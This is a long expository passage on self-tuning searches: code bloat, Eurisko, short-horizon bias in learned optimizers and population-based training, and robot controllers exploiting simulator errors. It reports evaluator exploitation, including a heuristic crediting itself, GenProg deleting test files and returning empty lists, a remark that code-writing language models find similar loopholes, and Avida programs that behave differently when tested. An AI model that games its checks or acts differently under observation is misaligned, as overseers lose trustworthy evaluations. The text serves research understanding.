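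This is a mild form of objective drift. The two programs have equal fitness, but over several generations the search favours the one that crossover is less likely to damage. Shortening the active code while the inactive code stays also makes damage less likely, so selection can also favour programs with shorter active code.

Bloat can halt the search in much the same way as a shrinking step size. If a program has 20 active instructions among 2,000, only about 1 per cent of cuts fall in active code, so nearly all its offspring behave exactly as it does, even though the crossover rate has not changed.

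A search may also drift toward large programs because there are more good ones to find, even if inactive code doesn't protect anything from crossover. Edmonds sampled 50,000 random expressions of different depths and found that better solutions to the four-input problem were much more common among the deeper ones. Edmonds cites William Langdon's work on this explanation for large programs.

Another explanation is removal bias. Crossover can remove a branch safely if the branch lies within inactive code, which limits its size. The replacement can be any size, so surviving offspring tend to be longer than their parents. A further theory is that larger programs become parents more often because crossover by itself produces many very small programs, which are usually too simple to do the task. All these effects can operate in the same run, so growth alone does not show that selection is favouring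 protected programs.

Evolved operators can make the growth worse. In some of Edmonds's runs, operators evolved that grafted several branches at once, and the solutions grew so fast that the search slowed down.

### Eurisko and the heuristic that took credit

Douglas Lenat's Eurisko took self-modification further than these systems, though it relied more on reasoning rules than on random variation. Lenat conceived the project in 1976 after AM, an earlier program that explored mathematics using many heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding promising lines of investigation. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown write that AM was limited because it could not discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Lenat intended Eurisko to discover heuristics as well as facts.

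This was harder than Lenat had expected. *EURISKO* (1983) explains that AM worked by modifying short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. Because Lisp is closely related to mathematics, a small change to the code for a useful mathematical concept often produced another useful concept, but the same kind of change to a heuristic almost always produced a useless rule. Lenat therefore designed a language that divided each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts, such as its conditions and actions, so that changing one part usually gave a meaningful new rule. Edmonds's operators similarly depended on the language they were written in.

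Eurisko treated heuristics as concepts like any other, so its heuristics could examine and rewrite heuristics, including themselves. Each concept had a value called Worth, from 0 to 1,000, which rose or fell with experience and influenced which rules the system preferred. Each also had a record of its creator. The journalist George Johnson describes how these records all named Lenat at first, but increasingly named heuristics that had produced new concepts.

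The system's best-known success was in a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Eurisko tested its designs in simulated battles. It found, for example, that ships could carry enough armour to be immune to energy guns, and the Worth of these guns fell from 500 to 100. Its fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the project had played the game before. The organizers then changed the rules, which removed most of the advantages of its unusual design, but Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new fleet.

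Eurisko was less successful at changing its own control procedure, which selected tasks and decided which heuristics to apply. Lenat had stored this procedure as a set of concepts so that the system could improve it, but reported that such changes "always resulted in bugs".

The scoring of heuristics had a more serious weakness. H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat's team could not see why until they followed its behaviour closely. Whenever the system made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, gaining credit without having contributed anything.

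This is evaluator exploitation, and it resembles the case where candidates could lower the constraint weights in their own genomes. A heuristic could edit the records that determined its Worth, whereas the Worth of an energy gun depended on the results of simulated battles. The problem was hard to fix because Eurisko's rules had access to all its code, including any safeguards the team might add. Lenat eventually protected a small part of the code from the rest of the system.

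## Short horizons when learning rules are optimised

A neural network learns through many small corrections to its weights, the numbers that determine its output. At each step, the training program measures the network's error, called the loss, on a small random batch of examples. It then computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way:

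θ ← θ − α · gradient.

Here θ denotes the weights and α the learning rate, which plays the same role as the step size in an evolution strategy. People usually lower the learning rate on a schedule during training, and finding a good schedule can take many trial runs.

An outer loop can tune the learning rate, or the whole update rule, to lower the loss that an inner loop reaches when it trains a network. Each change requires another stretch of training, and the outer loop may need thousands of changes, so it is rarely practical to finish training each time. The outer loop often scores a rule by the loss after a few hundred steps, although the rule will later run for tens of thousands. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) showed that this leads the outer loop to choose learning rates that are far too small, an effect known as short-horizon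 bias.

### A bowl with noisy gradients

Their model is a bowl-shaped loss with a different curvature hᵢ in each direction. To imitate the randomness of small batches, the bowl keeps its shape but its lowest point shifts at random in every step:

L̂(θ) = ½ Σ hᵢ(θᵢ − cᵢ)².

The shifts cᵢ have mean 0 and variance sᵢ². A step of gradient descent moves θᵢ to (1 − αhᵢ)θᵢ + αhᵢcᵢ. If Aᵢ is the expected value of θᵢ² before the step, the expected loss afterward is, apart from a constant,

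½ Σ hᵢ[(1 − αhᵢ)²Aᵢ + α²hᵢ²sᵢ²].

The first term in the brackets is what remains of the old error, and the second is new error from the noise. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the greedy learning rate, which is best for the next step alone:

α = Σ hᵢ²Aᵢ / Σ hᵢ³(Aᵢ + sᵢ²).

Steep directions dominate this formula because of the powers of hᵢ. Suppose two directions have curvatures of 1 and 0.01, both with a noise variance of 1, and training starts at (3, 30), so that each direction initially contributes 4.5 to the loss. The greedy rate is 0.91 in the first step, which removes most of the error in the steep direction. The remaining error there is mainly noise, and the quickest way to reduce it is to cut the rate, so the greedy rate falls to 0.52 in the second step and 0.19 in the tenth. At the tenth step, an update covers only about 0.2 per cent of the remaining distance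 in the shallow direction.

A more patient schedule keeps the rate at 1 for 240 steps and then lowers it to 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/11. Until the rate falls, noise in the steep direction adds 0.5 to the loss, but each step covers 1 per cent of the remaining distance in the shallow direction. The greedy schedule has the lower loss for the first eight steps, but after 250 steps its loss is about 2.4, compared with about 0.08 for the patient schedule. Low mutation rates won in Avida because, like the greedy schedule, they reduced immediate damage, although they also reduced later progress.

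The bias requires both noise and differences in curvature. If all directions have the same curvature and noise, they shrink together, and a single number A describes the state of the search. A lower A now means a lower A after any later step, so the greedy rate is best for every horizon.

Without noise, there is no jitter in the steep direction to suppress, so cutting the learning rate doesn't quickly lower the loss. The greedy choice is then optimal at every step, provided the outer loop also sets the momentum, the share of each step that carries over into the next. Greedily tuning both settings is equivalent to the conjugate gradient method, which reaches the lowest loss any gradient-based method can reach on such a bowl. In the two-direction example, it would reach the bottom in two steps.

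Wu and colleagues also tested a noisy bowl with 1,000 directions. After 250 steps, the expected loss was 63.86 with the greedy schedule, 42.19 with the best constant settings and 4.25 with a schedule tuned for the whole run. The tuned schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps, during which the loss in the steepest directions hardly fell. Without noise, the greedy and tuned schedules matched.

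### The same bias in neural networks

For a test on a real network, Wu and colleagues trained a small one to recognize handwritten digits. The learning rate followed the schedule

αₜ = α₀/(1 + t/5000)^β,

and the outer loop chose the starting rate α₀ and the decay exponent β. With a horizon of 100 steps, it chose a β more than a hundred times larger than with a horizon of 20,000. After 20,000 steps of training, the schedule chosen with the short horizon left a training loss more than a thousand times higher. The difference in classification errors was less drastic.

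In another experiment, the outer loop adjusted the learning rate and momentum during a single training run by looking five steps ahead. On handwritten digits and small colour photographs, the learning rate quickly fell to very low values wherever it started, and a hand-tuned constant rate did better in the long run. The team then tried to remove noise from the outer loop's lookahead by using one batch for all five steps. This instead produced learning rates so high that training became unstable.

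The outer loop in these experiments had far more computation than would be practical, so that it would thoroughly minimize its fitness function, the loss after a few steps. In some earlier trials, a less thorough outer loop had become stuck at settings that happened to work well. Improving the outer loop can therefore make the trained network worse. The loss after a few steps is a poor substitute for the intended objective, the loss at the end of training, and a better optimizer is more likely to find settings that lower the first but raise the second.

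Greedy tuning can still help if the initial settings are bad. In *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato (2021) update the learning rate and other settings every ten batches, using information from the last five steps. They acknowledge the risk of short-horizon bias, but report practical improvements from randomly chosen settings, which are easier to improve on than a carefully tuned schedule. Their method takes two to three times as long as ordinary training.

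### Population-based training

An outer loop can use selection instead of gradients. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) introduced a method that finds a schedule of hyperparameters while the networks train.

1. Train several dozen networks in parallel, each with its own learning rate and other settings.
2. After a fixed number of steps, rank them by current performance.
3. Replace the worst quarter with copies of networks from the best quarter, including both their weights and their settings.
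4. Multiply each copied setting by a random factor, such as 0.8 or 1.25, and continue training.

With enough computers, the search takes no longer than one ordinary training run. But the ranking depends on current performance, and lowering the learning rate usually improves performance at once. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) reports the effect on ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million labelled training photographs. Population-based training lowered the rate from the start, while a standard hand-tuned schedule raises it briefly and then keeps it high until the 30th pass through the data.

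Their correction, FIRE PBT, assumes that if two networks perform equally well and train with similar settings, the one that is improving faster will end up better. It divides the population into groups. One group, the greedy one, selects for current accuracy as usual and soon adopts low learning rates. To score a network in another group, the program copies its weights and trains the copy with the best settings from the greedy group. The faster the copy improves, the higher the original's fitness, even if the original's accuracy is still low. If the copy improves significantly faster than the greedy group's best network did at the same level of accuracy, the copy's weights replace that network's weights. More groups can be added in a chain, each responsible for an earlier part of the schedule.

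Dalibard and Jaderberg compared the resulting schedules by using each one to train new networks from scratch. Average test accuracy was 71.7 per cent with schedules from population-based training, 76.5 per cent with those from FIRE PBT and 76.6 per cent with the hand-tuned schedule, whose overall scale they had chosen from 50 random values. The correction recovered the accuracy that greedy selection had lost but did not improve on human tuning. On two simulated walking tasks, FIRE PBT learned faster and reached higher scores than both population-based training and random search.

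*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) traces the greediness to the interval between selections, which plays the same role as isolation time in nested evolution strategies. The experiments trained controllers for five simulated robots, with 32 networks in each experiment. Population-based training selected among the networks every million steps, while random search gave each network fixed random settings and copied nothing between networks. The next table shows typical scores for three of the robots.

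| Robot and training time | Random search | Population-based training | Several selection intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, 50 million steps | 9,021 | 8,348 | 9,266 |
| Humanoid, 1 billion steps | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Walker2D, 50 million steps | 3,309 | 3,822 | 3,852 |
| Walker2D, 1 billion steps | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |
| Hopper, 50 million steps | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,579 |
| Hopper, 1 billion steps | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |

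On Walker2D, population-based training was ahead of random search after 50 million steps but gained almost nothing in the next 950 million. After a billion steps, it trailed random search on four of the five robots.

The last column shows Doulazmi and colleagues' proposed method, in which four groups select every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps, respectively. Groups can exchange networks, but when a slow group takes a network from a faster one, it copies only the weights and keeps its own settings. Learning rates that a fast group has cut too early therefore cannot spread to the slow groups.

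Doulazmi and colleagues consider FIRE PBT's assumption about improvement rates strong, and prefer to let some networks train longer before judging them. They did not compare the two methods directly, partly because FIRE PBT has no public code. They also found that population-based training could fall behind independent runs even when every network had the same fixed settings, because repeated copying had made the networks too similar. Low learning rates cannot be the cause in that case.

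### Optimizers that are themselves learned

A learned optimizer replaces the update formula with a small neural network. The network computes the change to each weight from quantities such as the current gradient and a running average of past gradients. The outer loop usually trains this network to lower the loss on a collection of tasks. A learned optimizer may have no explicit learning rate, but Wu and colleagues warn that it can still contain a hidden schedule that suits only short runs.

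Long training runs are also hard to differentiate through. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) describes two problems, exploding gradients and the bias from cutting a run into short stretches. Its remedy combines two unbiased estimates of the outer gradient, one based on evolution strategies. Unbiased estimates solve only part of the problem, because the outer loop still optimizes for the total run length it was given.

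*Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) used a larger and more varied set of tasks, then had the finished optimizer train new ones from scratch. *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) instead started with ten random optimizers that trained each other. About every three hours, the program compared two of them on 100 tasks and kept the better one, along with the optimizer that had been training it. The outer gradients came from stretches of 200 to 800 steps.

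At first, the optimizers diverged or learned slowly. After several days, they matched Adam, a standard hand-designed optimizer, when Adam used one learning rate for all tasks. As they improved, they trained each other faster, and by the end of the ten-day run they outperformed Adam with a learning rate tuned for each task. These comparisons lasted 10,000 steps per task but used the same distribution of tasks as the training, so they do not test performance on new kinds of problems. Although the optimizers changed how fast they learned, what counted as success stayed the same, because they were scored by their loss on tasks they could not alter.

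Performance on new problems has been the main weakness of learned optimizers. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that VeLO failed to generalize to models with more than 600 million parameters, even though its training took 4,000 months of computation on Google's TPU chips. The paper's own optimizer, also called Celo2, was trained for only 4.5 hours on a graphics processor. It was trained on four tasks that involved classifying 8-by-8-pixel images, in runs of 100 to 2,000 steps, and the outer objective was the average loss during the run.

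Celo2 nevertheless outperformed both VeLO and tuned Adam in an image-classification run of 50,000 steps. It also remained stable when training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the networks in its training tasks. But Celo2 does not learn the overall learning rate or its schedule, so the user has to set both. In the main tests, the researchers tried seven learning rates for each task. An earlier version, Celo, did learn the schedule, and it failed to generalize to large tasks. Celo2 thus succeeds partly because the outer loop no longer tunes the setting most exposed to short-horizon bias.

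In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) instead change which parts of a run the outer loop trains on. If every practice run starts from a new random network, the optimizer gets most of its practice on the early steps. Their method saves a network at the point of lowest loss in a run and starts 80 per cent of later practice runs from a saved network. Used alone, these restarts made training unstable, because an untrained optimizer makes errors that accumulate. The method therefore has the optimizer imitate a hand-designed one at first, then gradually shifts the outer objective from imitation to the task loss.

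With this training, the accuracy of a simple learned optimizer on ImageNet rose from 32.1 to 75.2 per cent, while tuned Adam reached 74.0 per cent. Longer horizons account for only part of the gain. In tests on a small language model, imitation alone improved results substantially, and the restarts added more, especially late in training. With the method applied, Celo2 outperformed Muon, a strong hand-designed optimizer, on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon was better at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than the best hand-designed ones.

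### Discovered rules for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, such as points in a game, instead of correct answers. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues trained an update rule entirely in toy environments and found that agents using it could also learn to play Atari video games, though they report only "non-trivial performance" in the abstract. Google DeepMind later scaled up the approach, and *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes a rule that outperformed all existing ones on the Atari benchmark.

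The rule, known as DiscoRL, is a neural network that takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and outputs targets for the agent's next update. The outer loop adjusts this network to increase the rewards that agents earn after these updates. Each agent trained for 20 to 200 million steps before a new one replaced it, so the outer loop covered late stages of learning as well as early ones.

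A version trained on 57 Atari games also worked on several benchmarks it was not trained on, and Disco103, trained on 103 environments, was stronger still. These are single-agent tasks. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) notes that cooperation adds a difficulty, because each agent's updates change the experience its partner learns from.

In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) tested Disco103 under very different conditions, with small agents that trained for only 4 million steps and did not see images. Disco103 outscored DQN, a standard hand-designed method from 2015, on two of six tasks and lost on the other four. The test was small, with five agents per task. It shows that the rule's advantage does not carry over to every setting, but because the network, input and training time all changed together, it does not show which of these changes was responsible.

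Gaspard also trained a new teacher on 16 randomly generated games, using agents that lived for at most a million steps. Agents learned more with this teacher than with an untrained one on all 26 games in the study, but DQN remained ahead on most. The generated games lasted 128 steps and gave a reward at every step, so they may have offered little practice with delayed rewards. Acrobot, one of the human-designed tasks, requires an agent to build momentum before it can reach its goal. At 500,000 steps, agents with the new teacher almost always failed, while DQN had nearly reached its final score. By 4 million steps, four of the five agents with the new teacher had learned to reach the goal.

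### Language models as designers of optimizers

Language models can now rewrite an optimizer's code instead of adjusting its numbers. In Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, the method HADA evolves optimizers for problems without gradients, the kind that evolution strategies also address. Each optimizer includes a neural network that learns to control the search. One language-model agent edits the optimizer's code, while another edits the instructions of both agents. The outer objective is the share of the possible improvement that the optimizer achieves:

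score = (starting value − best value found) / (starting value − optimum).

To save computation, HADA evaluates each new design after five rounds of training, while the final design gets 20. After 100 evolution steps, the final design averaged 0.967 on 16 test functions, compared with 0.883 for the initial design, 0.894 for the best earlier learned optimizer and 0.834 for CMA-ES. Extra precision adds little to the score, since an optimizer that closes 99.99 per cent of the gap scores almost as much as one that finds the exact optimum.

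The short evaluation doesn't seem to have overstated the result, because the best design described from the evolution run had scored 0.971 after five rounds. But a design that improves slowly and would win after 20 rounds could still have lost the earlier comparisons, and the experiment did not test for such cases.

The "held-out" test functions were also not fully independent, because HADA scored its candidates on them throughout the evolution run, according to the paper's description. The functions were new to each optimizer's neural network, but they had already influenced which designs survived. Stronger evidence comes from four other settings, including path planning for drones, where Yu and colleagues applied the trained optimizers without further training and found no sign that HADA's design had overfitted. For problems with constraints or several objectives, they ran the evolution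 again from the best earlier design, so the good results there show that HADA can adapt to a new domain, but don't show that one finished optimizer works across all these domains.

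## Robot controllers that exploit their simulators

A search with a short horizon can go wrong even if every score is accurate. In evolutionary robotics, the scores are often inaccurate. Testing many candidates on a physical robot takes a long time, so researchers usually test them in a simulator, a simplified model of the robot and its surroundings. A candidate can score well because of an error in the simulated physics.

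### How selection finds simulator errors

A controller turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. It is often a small neural network, and its genome lists the network's connections and weights. A typical search evolves the controller as follows.

1. Build a controller from each genome and connect it to the simulated robot.
2. Advance the simulation in short time steps. In each step, calculate the sensor readings, run the controller and work out how the robot moves.
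3. After a set time, such as 20 simulated seconds, score the robot's behaviour with the fitness function.
4. Let the controllers with the best scores produce mutated offspring, and repeat.

The designer wants good performance on the physical robot, but selection acts on

score = real performance + simulator error.

Suppose real performance and error vary independently among the candidates and follow normal distributions, with the error's standard deviation half that of real performance. If the search picks the best of 1,000 candidates, about a fifth of the winner's lead over the average candidate comes from error. Its offspring inherit that advantage, and a mutation that increases the error raises the score as much as one that improves real performance by the same amount. Physical limits cap real performance but may not cap the error from a bug that supplies free energy, so the error can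 grow until it makes up most of the score.

### Bodies that made their own tests less precise

In one case from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, the candidates also influenced the size of the error. Nick Cheney and colleagues were evolving the bodies of soft robots made of small deformable cells. To save computation, their simulator chose its time step according to the number of cells. It treated large bodies as less stable and simulated them in shorter steps than small ones.

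The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the simulator's time steps long. Their lowest cells could therefore sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then corrected this by pushing the cells upward, which gave the robots energy they had not produced. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

A simple model shows why the time step matters so much. A cell moving downward at 1 metre per second can sink 0.1 millimetres into the simulated ground in a step of 0.0001 seconds, or 1 millimetre in a step ten times as long. If the ground pushes back like a spring, the energy it releases grows with the square of the depth, so the longer step can add up to a hundred times as much energy at each contact.

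The score was f(x, Δt(x)), where x is the robot and Δt is the time step. The number of cells was part of the solution, but it also controlled the evaluator's precision. Constraint weights in a genome create the same problem, but here nobody had decided to let the evaluator's settings evolve. The time step depended on the robot because of a shortcut for saving computation. Cheney's team fixed the problem by raising the minimum body size, damping contact with the ground and changing how the time step was calculated.

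GenProg is a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. In one set of experiments, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, which the experimenters had stored in text files. One candidate deleted those files when it ran. Because of how the test handled missing files, that candidate and all its competitors then received perfect scores, so selection could no longer distinguish between them.

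In another test, GenProg had to repair a sorting program, and the evaluator checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which counted as sorted. Language models that write programs have found similar loopholes.

### Falling, twitching and jumping creatures

Candidates can also exploit an evaluator that they cannot change. In the early 1990s Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks, together with the neural networks that moved them. For swimming, the simulator used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant within each time step. This worked for ordinary movements, but errors accumulated when parts moved quickly. Some creatures evolved to swim unrealistically fast by twitching small body parts.

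Fast movements are profitable because of the way the error grows. In the simplest version of Euler's method, the energy of a frictionless spring increases in every step by a factor of

1 + (ωΔt)²,

where ω measures how fast the spring oscillates. With time steps of 0.01 seconds, a spring with ω = 1 gains about 1 per cent in 100 steps, while one with ω = 10 gains about 170 per cent. Sims's simulator also had a bug in its handling of collisions. Creatures that knocked the corners of two body parts together in a certain way shot into the air, which earned them high scores for jumping.

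Sims's attempts to evolve walking failed because the fitness function rewarded speed from any source. It measured a creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Instead of developing legs, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to travel farther. Sims solved this by giving each creature time to settle before the measurement began. More accurate physics would have prevented the twitching but not the falling, because a real tower also moves when it falls.

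A corrected fitness function can have a new loophole. Peter Krcah evolved creatures to jump, and at first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most successful creatures were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some were just tall towers that stood still. Krcah then scored them by how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures' scores improved almost tenfold, which looked like a great success until Krcah watched them move. They had a heavy head on a long pole, and as they toppled head first, the foot of the pole swung high into the air. The collection therefore advises researchers to look at their simulated solutions regularly.

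An evaluator can still have such flaws after long use. A team at the University of Freiburg used a simple evolution strategy to train a neural network on the Atari game Q*bert. The network found a sequence of moves that made the game keep awarding points instead of advancing to the next level. This raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, had not known about the bug.

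### Programs that stopped copying themselves during tests

Predictable tests can make an evaluator exploitable. Charles Ofria was studying how self-copying programs like those in Avida cope with high mutation rates. To isolate this effect, Ofria wanted to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

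The programs' copying speeds stayed constant at first but later began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. They therefore passed the test while still copying themselves quickly in the main population.

Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment, which slowed the rise but did not stop it. Programs could raise their speed by performing certain tasks, and some now performed these tasks only at random. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then benefit from the extra speed.

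The test created a selection pressure that Ofria had not intended. A mutant had to copy itself slowly in the test to survive and quickly in the main population to spread, so selection favoured any mutation that made it behave differently in the two places. The solution was to track copying speeds along each line of descent in the main population and eliminate any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

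Predictable tests also undermined a learning experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune. They evolved neural networks whose connections could change during an agent's lifetime in response to rewards and punishments. The agents had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The experimenters reassigned these roles at random in every generation so that evolution could not build the answers into the genome. But the best networks had hardly any connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so an agent only had to reverse its response each time. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

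### What the anecdotes can establish

The collection's organizers asked for stories on the field's mailing lists and received 90. They chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, and the researchers involved became co-authors. These first-hand accounts prove that evaluator exploitation happens with many kinds of evaluator. They cannot show how often it happens, because nobody counted the experiments without such surprises and the organizers selected the most striking stories. Some of the 32 cases are also valid solutions that the experimenters had not expected, or parallels with biology, rather than exploits.

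The collection suggests that a mismatch between intended and actual selection is probably the most common surprise in the field, based on the judgement of experienced practitioners rather than measurement. It proposes surveying researchers as one way to find out how common surprises are. Published experiments are a poor substitute for a survey, because papers usually report only the final, successful version.

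Most of the searches in these anecdotes did not tune themselves, so a search can exploit its evaluator without self-tuning. Self-tuning might still make exploitation more frequent or help a search find flaws sooner. Testing this would require running the same search on the same simulator with fixed and self-adapted settings, and none of the anecdotes includes that comparison.

### Noise and the reality gap

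The reality gap is the loss of performance when a controller evolved in simulation runs on a physical robot. The roboticist Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 that programs that worked well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail completely on real ones. In 1995, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether a carefully built simulator could avoid this failure in *Noise and The Reality Gap*.

The researchers used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. They measured how its motors and sensors behaved and fitted a mathematical model to the data. The controllers were neural networks for two tasks. One task was to move around a small arena without hitting the walls or four cylinders, and the other was to approach a desk lamp.

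For the obstacle task, the fitness function was

F = V(1 − √D),

where V is the total speed of the wheels and D is the size of the overall difference between left and right. A robot that turned equally often in both directions had a D near zero. The formula does not mention obstacles, because a robot in a cluttered arena has to avoid them to keep moving fast.

The team evolved controllers with no simulated noise, with noise at the level measured on the real robot, and with noise at twice that standard deviation. They did five runs for each combination of task and noise level, 30 in all. In each run, a population of 64 controllers went through 1,000 evaluations. The team then loaded the evolved controllers onto the Khepera and scored each one out of ten for how well it behaved in simulation and for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulation. The averages were as follows.

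| Simulated noise | Obstacles: behaviour | Obstacles: match | Light: behaviour | Light: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Doubled | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Realistic noise gave the best averages in every column, and the failures show why. One controller that evolved without noise circled the arena by turning exactly 90 degrees every time. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it could not follow this route. Its network also made no use of the sensors on one side, and the robot hit obstacles.

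Controllers could also exploit too much noise in the simulator. One light-seeking controller used two sensors, each of which drove the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, the sensors received too little light to drive both wheels together. In the simulator, the doubled noise occasionally pushed both readings over the threshold, which drove the robot forward. The physical robot had less noise and jittered from side to side, sometimes backing away from the lamp. The match between its simulated and real behavior scored only 2 out of 10.

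The experiment is limited because the researchers awarded the marks themselves, did only five runs per condition, and used the Khepera, a robot that is unusually easy to simulate. Jakobi and colleagues expected accurate simulation to become much harder as a robot's interactions with its environment grew more complex.

### Remedies for an inaccurate simulator

Jakobi later developed minimal simulations, which model only the features of the world that the robot needs for its task. All other details of the simulator vary at random from trial to trial, so a controller cannot rely on them. The modelled features also vary somewhat, so that the controller can tolerate small errors in the model.

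Suppose a controller gains 5 points when an arbitrary detail of the simulator has one value and loses 5 when it has another. If the detail never changes, the controller may keep its 5 points in every generation. If the two values occur equally often, its average gain is zero, so the detail gives it no selective advantage. The method needs enough trials per controller for good and bad luck to average out, and the designer has to decide correctly which features matter.

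Jakobi's *Running Across the Reality Gap* used the method to evolve neural networks for an eight-legged robot about 30 centimetres long. Each leg had two motors, so the controller had to coordinate 16, compared with two on the Khepera. A detailed simulation of so many moving parts would have been much harder to build.

Another approach is to leave the simulator's errors in place and try to predict where they matter. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes a transferability function, which uses a description of a solution to estimate how well its simulated behaviour will carry over to the real device. Tests of a few candidates on the physical robot provide the data for these estimates, and the search then favours candidates that perform well in simulation and seem likely to transfer.

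Suppose one gait covers 12 metres in simulation but only 2 on the real robot, while another covers 8 in simulation and 7 in reality. If the first gait involves a lot of sliding, the algorithm can predict that other sliding gaits will transfer poorly without testing each of them. However, it may also avoid a good gait in a region that the simulator models badly. The transferability function can itself be wrong, since its accuracy is limited by the physical tests it is based on.

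A search can also produce a range of candidates in simulation and then choose among them by testing on the robot. The collection describes a method by Antoine Cully and colleagues for keeping a six-legged robot walking after damage. Before any damage occurs, a simulated search collects fast gaits that use the legs in many different proportions. If a leg breaks, the robot tries some of these gaits and, in less than two minutes, finds one that still works.

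Finally, evolution can continue on the physical robot. Jakobi and colleagues cite an earlier study of the Khepera in which controllers transferred badly from simulation but became robust after a few more generations in the real world. But physical tests have peculiarities too. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish two frequencies. After 5,000 generations it worked perfectly, but only at the laboratory's temperature and with the quirks of that particular chip. It performed worse when Thompson disabled elements not connected to the main circuit.

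The reality gap remains a research problem. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey of its causes, remedies and measures, calls it "very complex yet very important". Its size depends on the robot, the task and the simulator, so no single figure can describe it. Even in the Khepera experiments with realistic noise, individual controllers' marks ranged from 6 to 10.

### Why robot bodies stop evolving early

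A controller adapts to its body as well as to its simulator. When a search evolves the controller and body together, this adaptation can cause premature convergence even if the simulator is accurate.

Cheney, Bongard and colleagues (2017) use a four-legged robot to illustrate the problem in *Scalable Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Embodied Machines*. The robot's controller has evolved to swing each leg with just enough force for a successful step. A mutation then lengthens the legs. Longer legs could make the robot faster, but the old controller applies too little force to move them properly, so the robot stumbles and selection removes it. If nearly every change to the body has this effect, the body stops evolving while the controller continues to improve.

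Cheney and colleagues' remedy was to protect new bodies while their controllers readapted. A fixed protection period would have been hard to choose, like the isolation time in a nested evolution strategy, so they recorded how many generations had passed since each robot's body last changed. A robot could eliminate another only if it performed better and its body had changed more recently. A new body therefore competed with bodies whose controllers had had no more time to adapt.

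The researchers tested this on soft robots of up to 125 cells and scored each robot by how far it travelled. Mutations were equally likely to affect the body or the controller. Each method had 30 runs of 5,000 generations.

| Method | Average distance, in cell widths | New bodies that started behind their parent and overtook it, per run |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 21.7 | 1.4 |
| Protection after a change to the controller | 22.0 | 1.3 |
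| Protection after a change to the body | 32.0 | 76.7 |

The second method, a control, protected robots with new controllers in the same way. It also kept more variety in the population but did not significantly improve the distance, so the benefit came from protecting new bodies specifically. Without protection, the robots hardly improved after generation 1,000, whereas with protected bodies their average distance rose from 25.9 to 32.0 over the same period. In preliminary trials, changing the ratio of body to controller mutations, even to 99 to 1 in either direction, had not solved the problem.

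For larger robots of up to 1,000 cells, the researchers set a minimum change for a body to count as new, so that a robot could not regain its protection through a trivial mutation. Of the thresholds they tried, a change to more than 20 per cent of the cells worked best. In harder trials with neural-network controllers, robots travelled 13.9 cell widths without protection, 17.2 with protection after any change to the body, and 31.3 with protection only after changes above the threshold.

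### Better bodies that the search missed

The results with protection suggest that ordinary searches miss good bodies, but do not show which ones. Mertan and Cheney (2024) looked for specific examples in *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control*. They evolved two-dimensional soft robots on grids of 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 cells to cross flat ground or a moving bridge. In some runs, a neural network controller evolved together with the body. In others, only the body evolved, and a fixed rule made all active cells expand and contract in turn.

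The fixed rule led to better robots in all four combinations of grid and terrain, with ten runs of each kind. Mertan and Cheney then took the bodies that had evolved with the fixed rule and trained new neural networks to control them. In three of the four combinations, these networks performed significantly better than networks that had evolved with their bodies. The joint search had therefore missed bodies that neural networks could control well.

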